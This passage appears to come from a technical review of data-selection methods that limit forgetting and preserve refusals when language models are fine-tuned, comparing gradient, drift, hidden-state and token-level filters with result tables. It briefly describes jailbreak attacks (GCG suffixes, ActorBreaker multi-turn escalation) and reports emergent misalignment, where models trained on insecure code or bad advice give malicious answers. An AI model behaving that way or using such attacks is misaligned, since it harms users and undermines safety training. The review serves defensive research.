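| None (original model) | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
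| All | 11.3 | 24.2 | 10.8 | 1.9 | 15.5 | 0.8 |
| Random half | 14.6 | 30.3 | 15.8 | 2.9 | 26.4 | 0.8 |
| GrADS half | 21.3 | 31.2 | 25.3 | 4.7 | 26.5 | 1.4 |

GrADS retained more than random selection in every column, but the losses were still very large. On C-Eval, it prevented only 3 to 19 percent of the loss seen with random selection. Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 79.5 percent on GSM8K over training on all the data, but that percentage is large mainly because the baseline scores are so low.

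Several of these C-Eval scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing. After training on all the medical data, the model followed the instruction to choose an option only 23 percent of the time. Much of the drop in scores may therefore come from a suppressed tendency to answer in the right format, and GrADS may partly be preserving that tendency. Liu and colleagues compare GrADS with LESS on the domain tests but not on forgetting, so these results do not show whether gradient length or direction better predicts forgetting.

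#### Long gradients and safety

Bach and colleagues tested gradient length more directly, mainly to study the loss of safety training. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers. They chose either the examples with the longest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median length, or a random sample. The table shows the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests in a standard test that the model fulfills.

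| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Longest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Every fine-tuned model was trained on the same number of examples, so the amount of data can't explain the differences. Examples with short gradients did even less harm. When Bach and colleagues trained models on four datasets in turn, choosing examples with the shortest gradients instead of moderate ones lowered the average attack success rate from 10.2 to 8.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 18.3 to 13.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. But it also lowered average task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points across three models.

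The effect on ordinary abilities was less consistent. After learning GSM8K and then two other datasets, Qwen3-4B scored 61.8 percent on GSM8K when its training examples were selected for moderate gradients and 37.8 percent when they were selected at random. Selecting for moderate gradients gave a lower score right after GSM8K training (69.9 compared with 76.6 percent), but the model lost far less of it afterward. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B forgot little, and both retained slightly more with random selection.

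#### Whether clipping is a fair comparison

Bach and colleagues found that capping the length of long gradients helped less than removing the examples that produced them. The best setting for this capping, called gradient clipping, lowered the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7 to 31.2 percent, compared with 10.2 percent when they selected examples with moderate gradients. If long gradients did harm only by producing large steps, clipping should have worked as well as removal. They conclude that the problem lies in the examples themselves and not just in the size of their gradients.

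Clipping is a weak test of whether gradient length itself causes forgetting, because it usually caps only a batch's average gradient. If a batch contains the gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (5, 0.5). Capping its length at 0.5 gives about (0.50, 0.05), so the first gradient still contributes ten times as much as the second. Bach and colleagues also used AdamW, which largely cancels any uniform rescaling of the gradients. Scaling each example's gradient to the same length before averaging would show whether length matters.

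#### Whether long gradients share a direction

Bach and colleagues suspected that long gradients push a model back towards its state before safety training. To test this, they measured how gradient length correlated with cosine similarity to the direction leading back to the pretrained model. The correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.41 in the parts of the final layer that they highlight, but was close to zero in the middle layers and in Llama's final layer as a whole.

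These correlations do not clearly support the explanation. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so by Bach and colleagues' definitions, a step on an example with a positive cosine moves them away from the pretrained model. The models' outputs are better evidence for a return to pretrained behaviour, because training on examples with large gradients left the output probabilities closer to the pretrained model's than training on examples with moderate gradients did.

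Bach and colleagues' analysis relates gradient direction to gradient length, not to the damage an example causes. They never select examples by direction, so they can't say whether doing so would protect safety better than selecting by length.

#### Cheaper measures that track length

Gradient length may itself be a proxy for answer length or loss. In Bach and colleagues' sample of Dolly, answers averaged 202 tokens in the group with the shortest gradients, 55 in the moderate group and 12 in the group with the longest. The average loss per token was 1.7, 2.3 and 5.2, respectively. Bach and colleagues attribute the long gradients to a mismatch in format, because the model would normally write a full reply but the training answer is only a word or two. Dropping very short answers, or answers with a high loss, might work just as well without computing any gradients, but they do not test either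 method.

*DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss instead of gradients to decide how much weight each training example gets. Early in training, it favours examples that the original model already predicts well, which should disturb that model least. It gradually shifts towards examples that the current model predicts badly, from which it can learn more. It also favours varied examples.

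The loss-based scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with validation-based estimates of each example's contribution. Replacing them with gradient-based scores changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 percent and took about twice as long. This comparison does not isolate forgetting, but it means that anyone proposing a gradient method should show that gradients add something a single forward pass can't provide.

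### Measuring drift after a trial run

Gradient scores try to predict what training will do. A developer who can afford an extra fine-tuning run can simply train the model once and see what changed. Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*, build a method on this idea:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the new task without any protection. They call this copy the navigator, although it has nothing to do with the proxy model of the same name in OGS.
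2. Run the original model and the copy on a large pool of synthetic instructions and score each one by how far their predictions differ.
3. Select 5 percent of the pool, favouring high scores and variety.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the new task, with a penalty for changing its predictions on the selected examples. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another's output probabilities.

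The score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the original model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the copy gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. The method averages this over the tokens in an example, with less weight on tokens where the original model's prediction was less certain.

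The copy has been through a whole training run, so its drift includes the effects of curvature, the optimizer and changing gradients, which a gradient cosine measured at the start of training leaves out. But drift shows only which old behaviour changed and not which training examples were responsible, so NADS keeps all the new data and chooses what to protect.

Zhang, Wu and Du trained three models on Magicoder, a set of coding instructions. Each cell shows the average score on four general tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, followed by the score on HumanEval, a programming test. LER, another method for choosing replay examples, was the strongest alternative overall on two of the three models.

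| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.0 / 28.2 | 47.2 / 35.8 | 63.1 / 61.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.5 / 45.1 | 40.3 / 58.2 | 57.5 / 75.8 |
| Random replay | 37.8 / 41.8 | 40.5 / 54.1 | 57.7 / 72.5 |
| LER | 40.5 / 43.1 | 45.4 / 56.1 | 61.2 / 72.2 |
| NADS | 42.5 / 44.4 | 46.4 / 57.9 | 62.2 / 74.5 |

NADS prevented 84 to 92 percent of the drop in general ability and lost at most 1.4 points on HumanEval. A controlled comparison on the Llama model suggests that the choice of examples matters, not just the distillation. With the same penalty and number of examples, the general average was 38.0 percent for random examples, 38.8 for examples chosen by perplexity and 42.5 for NADS. Removing only the drift score from NADS reduced the average to 37.6.

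Random examples helped surprisingly little, since other work has found that even small amounts of replay prevent much of the forgetting. This may be because the model barely changes on many examples in the synthetic pool, so a random sample would mostly protect behaviour that was never at risk.

The paper also reports that LESS had a general average of 40.7 percent on the Llama model. Zhang, Wu and Du say this result doesn't directly rank LESS against NADS, because LESS trained on a tenth of the new data without distillation, while NADS used all of it plus the protected examples. They don't test a gradient score for choosing which synthetic examples to protect, which would have compared gradients and drift fairly.

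#### Forecasting forgetting from earlier runs

Checking every old example after a trial run takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of thousands of them. Jin and Ren avoid this by using the regular pattern they found. They measure forgetting on 30 documents after fine-tuning on a new task, then estimate it for the rest from records of how earlier tasks affected them. Recommendation systems use the same technique, called matrix completion, to predict a new customer's tastes from a few ratings.

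For an instruction-tuned OLMo model, the best version predicted which answers would turn from right to wrong with an F1 score of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing and 100 for perfect prediction. F1 combines the share of predicted cases that were correct with the share of real cases that the method found. A simpler version scored 55.8 by adding two numbers, one for how disruptive the task was and one for how fragile the example was. Most of the accuracy therefore came from these two numbers.

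The main alternative in these tests used a trained text encoder to compare the meaning of the new task with that of the old example, and it scored 55.5. Jin and Ren adapted it from their earlier paper, *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), which also added a term for how often the model had forgotten each example before. On new kinds of task, all the methods' scores fell to between 42.9 and 44.1, so neither approach had a clear advantage.

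In most settings, replaying the documents with the highest predicted forgetting reduced the rise in loss on other pretraining documents significantly more than random replay did. It did not significantly improve scores on separate benchmarks. The forecasts also require records from dozens of earlier fine-tuning runs, which few developers will have for their own model.

### Features of the text

The cheapest signals come from the text itself or from one pass of the original model over it. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use three of them to filter preference data, in which each example pairs a better response with a worse one. Their method, BALIGN, gives an example a higher risk score for each of these features:

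- **Reference margin:** the original model already finds one response much more probable than the other, per token. If it prefers the better response, there is little left to learn, and if it prefers the worse one, correcting it takes a large change.
- **Length difference:** one response is much longer than the other. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens, so the extra length can enlarge the update without adding information about quality.
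- **Word overlap:** the prompt and better response use much the same vocabulary as a set of general examples, as measured by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to rare words.

Kim and colleagues justify the third feature by arguing that examples with different vocabulary update different parameters, so their gradients are nearly orthogonal and training on one should not affect performance on the other. This is plausible for the table of input vectors, where each token has its own row. But every other layer processes all tokens with the same weights, so two texts with no words in common can still have strongly opposed gradients.

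Kim and colleagues sorted preference data into buckets by each feature and trained a model on each bucket. The table shows the drop in general ability for the four buckets with the lowest risk scores.

| Bucket | Reference margin | Length difference | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |

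Forgetting rose steadily with the reference margin and less regularly with the length difference. It did not rise with word overlap, which fits Jin and Ren's finding that similarity of wording hardly correlates with forgetting. Preference learning was better when overlap was low, with gains of 3.8 and 3.9 points in the first two buckets and 2.6 in the fourth. Kim and colleagues therefore use overlap as a guide to learning and the other two features as guides to retention. They do not measure the cosines between gradients, so the link between word overlap and gradient orthogonality remains untested.

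### Head-to-head comparisons and gaps

Of these comparisons, only Zhang and colleagues' comparison of OGS with GrADS tests gradient direction against gradient length as a rule for choosing training data and then measures forgetting. OGS without replay retained slightly more general ability than a simplified version of GrADS, but the gap was under a point, too small to settle whether direction is the better signal.

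Nobody has compared gradient direction with drift, loss or answer length under equal conditions. A useful experiment would score one pool of candidates by all of these signals, train on the same number of examples chosen by each, and measure the loss on old data not used in the scoring. It should also record how far the parameters move in each run, since a model usually forgets less when its parameters move less.

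A further test should isolate direction by checking whether, among candidates with similar gradient lengths, losses and answer lengths, those that oppose the reference direction cause more forgetting than those that agree with it. Yang and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this when the old answers are shaky and the steps are short. Jin and Ren's results suggest that the effect could be very small for knowledge the model learned well in pretraining.

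## Using gradient similarity to protect safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. Gradient scores can help protect refusals too, but this requires a different reference set. That set consists of harmful requests, each paired with an unsafe response that complies, a safe response that refuses, or both.

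### Three possible reference directions

Safe responses work like the general examples in earlier sections. The model should go on giving them, so a candidate whose gradient has a negative inner product with theirs threatens that behaviour. The sign is reversed for unsafe responses, because a step on a candidate whose gradient aligns with theirs lowers their loss and makes them more probable. A filter that uses unsafe responses should therefore remove the candidates with the highest inner products.

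The third option uses the difference between the two. Let g_unsafe and g_safe be the average gradients for the two kinds of response. A small plain gradient step on a candidate with gradient g lowers the unsafe loss by about η(g · g_unsafe) and the safe loss by about η(g · g_safe). Since the loss is a negative log-probability, the log-probability of the unsafe responses, minus that of the safe ones, rises on average by about

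η g · (g_unsafe − g_safe)

A positive value means that the step shifts the model from refusing towards complying.

Unsafe responses may give a more reliable direction than safe ones. A safety-trained model has usually learned its refusals well, so their gradients may be small and hard to estimate. It assigns unsafe responses low probability, which should give them larger gradients.

### The two-sided score

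He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, showed that fine-tuning on harmless-looking examples can weaken refusals, and that some examples weaken them much more than others. They ranked examples by the difference score above, without the factor η, after scaling the gradients to remove the effect of length. Their reference set contained only ten harmful requests, each with an unsafe and a safe response. They computed gradients from the first ten tokens of each response, because it is usually clear by then whether the model will comply.

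A filter based on the score removes the highest-ranked examples and keeps the lowest-ranked ones. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 lowest-ranked examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The model then fulfilled 3.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 13.0 percent after training on 100 random examples. With Dolly, the rate was 17.5 percent after training on the lowest-ranked examples and 8.2 percent after training on random ones. The Dolly results varied a lot between runs, but they don't suggest that the filter helped.

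A one-sided score, which used only the unsafe responses, did worse. On both datasets, the examples it ranked as safest weakened refusals more than random examples did. He et al. suspect a confounding factor that similarity to unsafe responses does not capture.

Safe and unsafe responses to the same request may have a lot in common, such as their subject. Suppose g_unsafe is (3, 1) and g_safe is (3, −1), where the first entry is the shared part. A candidate with gradient (0.8, −0.6) has an inner product of 1.8 with g_unsafe, while a candidate with gradient (0, 1) has an inner product of 1. A one-sided filter, which uses only g_unsafe, would therefore remove the first candidate before the second. The difference direction, g_unsafe − g_safe, is (0, 2), which gives the candidates scores of −1.2 and 2. The negative score shows that the first candidate favours refusal. Its high one-sided score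 came from the shared part.

### SafeTulu

Reddy and colleagues returned to a one-sided score but applied it on a much larger scale. They used SimpleLoRIF with the Qwen3-0.6B proxy to compare each of the about 940,000 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, with clusters of unsafe responses from the SafeRLHF dataset. They removed the 20 percent of examples most similar to their nearest cluster and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

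They trained four larger models on SafeTulu and on four alternatives:

- all of Tulu 3
- Tulu 3 with a random 20 percent removed
- Tulu 3 without the 20 percent that a language-model judge, Qwen3-8B, rated least safe
- Tulu 3 without the 20 percent that ranked highest on the two-sided score

The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The first figure in each cell is for GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. The second is for ActorBreaker, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation.

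| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 / 43.0 | 38.0 / 42.7 | 48.3 / 47.0 | 11.7 / 41.7 |
| Random removal | 52.0 / 41.7 | 40.0 / 43.3 | 48.0 / 46.0 | 9.7 / 43.7 |
| Language-model judge | 47.3 / 39.7 | 39.0 / 41.7 | 46.3 / 45.7 | 8.7 / 43.3 |
| Two-sided score | 46.3 / 42.0 | 35.3 / 43.3 | 49.0 / 46.7 | 9.3 / 41.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 / 36.3 | 30.3 / 39.7 | 41.3 / 43.3 | 7.0 / 37.7 |

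SafeTulu had the lowest attack success rate in all eight comparisons. Under GCG, the rate fell from 47.7 to 37 percent for Qwen, from 38 to about 30 percent for the small Llama model and from 48 to 41 percent for Olmo. Removing data at random had little consistent effect, so training on less data does not explain the improvement. Some of the gaps between filters are uncertain. For Olmo under GCG, SafeTulu's rate was 5 points lower than the judge's, with a standard error of about 3.3 points on the difference.

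It is less clear why SafeTulu beat the two-sided score. The filters differ both in whether they subtract a safe direction and in whether they use clusters or a single average, and Reddy and colleagues do not test these choices separately.

They also don't report attack success before training on Tulu 3, so the results show which dataset produces the safest model, but not how much of its original safety a model keeps.

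#### Capability and over-refusal

Filtering does not seem to have made the model less capable or more inclined to refuse everything, either of which could by itself lower attack success. The next table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, coding and medicine, and the over-refusal rate, the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refuses.

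| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 33.0 / 65.3 | 25.2 / 70.9 | 22.1 / 49.5 | 50.9 / 68.6 |
| Random removal | 36.5 / 69.7 | 25.3 / 61.6 | 21.5 / 47.7 | 51.2 / 63.8 |
| SafeTulu | 37.8 / 65.1 | 25.3 / 67.1 | 22.2 / 51.1 | 51.3 / 66.5 |

Qwen's apparent gain in capability over the full dataset is mostly noise, because its scores after training on all of Tulu 3 varied widely between runs. Average capability was similar with SafeTulu and random removal in every model. With SafeTulu, over-refusal stayed within 4 points of the full-data rate but was higher than with random removal in three of the four models, so slightly greater caution may explain a little of the safety gain. Using the judge raised over-refusal by 4 to 8 points relative to the full dataset in three models.

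#### How much to remove

Reddy and colleagues tried other removal fractions on Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows the success rate of the GCG attack.

| Share removed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient filter | 38.0 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| Language-model judge | 38.0 | 36.3 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |

The benefit of gradient filtering had disappeared by 40 percent. The judge worked best at 10 percent, so comparing the filters at 20 percent understates the judge's performance. With each filter at its best fraction, the gradient filter's lead shrinks from 8.7 points to 4.7.

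Reddy and colleagues suggest that heavier filtering begins to remove data that support safety. The 20 percent filter already discarded 41 percent of WildGuardMix and 39 percent of WildJailbreak, two parts of Tulu 3 that deal with harmful requests. At least one of the discarded examples is a plain refusal. A one-sided score can mistakenly discard a refusal that shares a subject with an unsafe response. Setting aside the safety data before filtering would be a simple way to test whether such mistakes matter.

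### Removing harmful examples or keeping orthogonal ones

Unlike Orthogonal Gradient Selection (OGS), SafeTulu's filter removes examples at only one end of the ranking. It keeps all the others, including those that are orthogonal to the unsafe direction and those that oppose it. An orthogonality score would remove examples from both ends. If the cosines were spread evenly around zero, half of the examples it removed would make unsafe responses less likely, and it would keep half of the examples that SafeTulu removes.

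As earlier sections explained, noise and the switch to a proxy model change the end of a ranking less than the middle. This may be one reason scores from a small Qwen model worked for Llama and Olmo.

SafeTulu is therefore good evidence that examples whose gradients align strongly with a harmful direction are worth removing, but it provides no evidence that orthogonal examples are better than ones that push the model towards refusal.

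*Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DualSelect, which computes its reference direction from safe responses. At the start of each pass through the data, it picks safe responses that the model currently fits badly and whose gradients conflict with the new task. This should help avoid the small gradients of refusals that the model has already learned well. Within each batch, it then favours training examples with a low loss and a high cosine with the reference direction. On a dataset containing some unsafe examples, DualSelect's average safety score was at least 5.1 points higher than that of the strongest alternative. This gain does not come from selection alone, because DualSelect also adds a multiple of the reference gradient to every update.

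### Tracing emergent misalignment

In the cases so far, the unsafe responses were known in advance. Emergent misalignment is harder to anticipate because training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may then give malicious advice in ordinary conversation.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients reveal the connection. They used two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the other on Mistral Small 24B. They asked each model questions unrelated to programming and kept the clearly harmful answers. Then they scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code examples by their average gradient similarity to those answers.

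An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen, only slightly better than chance, and 0.865 for Mistral, a clear separation.

However, the harmful answers and the gradients both came from models that were already misaligned. When Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients with the original models, before the insecure-code training, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. A developer screening the data in advance would have learned almost nothing from these scores. After the training, the model assigns relatively high probability to both the insecure code and the harmful answers, so the similarity of their gradients may partly reflect that instead of a shared cause.

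The scores also transferred unevenly between models. The misaligned Mistral model separated the code almost as well when the harmful answers came from Qwen, with an AUC of 0.832. In the opposite direction the AUC was 0.247, so the secure examples usually scored higher and a filter using those scores would have removed mostly secure examples.

#### Retraining without the influential examples

A high AUC does not prove that the high-scoring examples cause the misbehaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested for causation by removing examples and retraining. They fine-tuned their main model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

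Removing a random 20 percent of the examples barely changed this figure. Removing the 20 percent with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40 percent, while removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each condition, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Plain cosine similarity separated the examples nearly as well as a version that corrected for curvature. An example's loss and length take less compute to measure, but neither predicted its influence well, which is some evidence that gradients add information.

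The filter gave weak protection. It left most of the misalignment in place, and even the low-scoring examples were harmful when used alone. Part of the difference between examples came from how well they taught the narrow task. The model gave bad advice within the domain slightly less than 80 percent of the time after training on only the lowest-scoring 20 percent of examples, compared with about 95 percent after training on the full set.

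This method also needs a misaligned model to compute scores, so a developer would have to train once, find the problem, filter the data and train again. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one model helped filter data for other models, but less well than those models' own scores.

### Alternatives to gradient direction

Other methods protect refusals without comparing gradient directions. Bach and colleagues filter the data by gradient length, which requires no safety examples, and SafeGrad changes the updates instead of the data. There are also filters that use hidden states, learned weights or the loss on individual tokens.

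#### DataShield

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes as it reads text. The compliance direction is the average hidden state for responses that comply with harmful requests minus the average for refusals. An example's score measures how far its training response moves the hidden state along this direction, starting from the end of the prompt. Computing the scores requires only forward passes.

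The method is based on the finding that fine-tuned models still represent harmful and harmless requests differently but comply with both more readily than before. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning suppresses refusal without erasing the model's knowledge of which requests are harmful.

They compared filters by using each one to remove 20 percent of 10,000 examples, then training on the rest. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. SEAL is a learned filter, described in the next part.

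| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Unfiltered | 47.5 | 80.0 | 21.5 | 51.5 |
| Two-sided gradient score | 34.0 | 70.5 | 10.5 | 54.5 |
| SEAL | 21.5 | 55.0 | 9.5 | 28.0 |
| DataShield | 14.5 | 37.5 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

DataShield did best in all four columns, and the two-sided gradient score did worst among the filters. The table leaves out two sets of Dolly results because the paper gives identical figures for different models in some rows, which looks like a copying error. The comparison provides little evidence about SafeTulu's version of gradient filtering, which uses whole responses and clusters.

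With the best filter, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 37.5 percent after training on Dolly, compared with 13.0 percent after training on only 1,000 random Dolly examples. As with general abilities, training on less data can protect a model more than careful filtering, but the model also learns less.

#### SEAL

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns a weight for every training example. It looks for weights that make a model trained on the weighted data also fit a separate set of safe examples. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The full algorithm trains two copies of the model, one on the weighted data and the other on both the weighted data and the safe examples. If the second copy fits an example worse than the first, the example probably conflicts with the safe data, and the algorithm lowers its weight.

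Shen and colleagues tested SEAL on 112,000 examples, about a fifth of them potentially unsafe. They measured a win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the responses of a Llama-3-8B model trained on the filtered data to those of a model trained on all of it. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the win rate was 69.3 percent with SEAL and 56.3 percent with random selection. When the fine-tuning data were all harmless, the win rate for a Llama 2 model was 52.6 percent with SEAL and 53.5 percent with random selection. SEAL seems best suited to finding openly unsafe examples in mixed data. In one test, learning the weights took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

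#### Selecting tokens

Filtering out whole examples discards useful text along with the harmful part. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOSS, which instead excludes individual tokens from the training loss. TOSS compares each token's loss under two reference models, one trained on harmful responses and the other on useful ones. A token gets a high score if the first model predicts it much better than the second, and TOSS excludes the highest-scoring 10 percent of tokens.

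On the same mixed dataset, TOSS won 87.5 percent of HEx-PHI comparisons for Llama-3-8B, compared with 68.8 percent for SEAL. On ordinary instructions, TOSS won 68.4 percent and SEAL 57.4 percent. A version that used the same scores to drop whole examples did substantially worse, which supports selecting at a finer level.

#### Scores from other models

*DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a different method with the same name. In each of three source models, it finds 16 main directions in the hidden states of safe responses and 16 in those of unsafe ones. An example's risk is the share of its hidden state's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the unsafe directions, minus the share in the safe subspace, averaged over the three models. Replacing the subspaces with single averages raised the attack success rate on HEx-PHI from 7.6 to 19.3 percent for Qwen3-4B.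 A single average may therefore miss much of what distinguishes safe from unsafe text, at least in hidden states.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the two-sided gradient score transfers between models. They trained four models on Dolly data filtered with scores from either another model or the target itself. Switching to the target's own gradients lowered the HarmBench attack success rate from 47.1 to 27.8 percent for Phi-3-medium and from 36.8 to 28.1 percent for Gemma-2-27B, but raised it from 18.8 to 29.1 percent for Gemma-3-12B. SafeTulu's success with a proxy from another model family may therefore not extend to every gradient score.

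Scoring about 14,000 Dolly examples with Gemma-2-27B as the target took 503 minutes with the two-sided gradient score and 64 minutes with Wu and colleagues' method. Much of the difference comes from computing gradients on the 27-billion-parameter target, which Reddy and colleagues avoided by using a small proxy.
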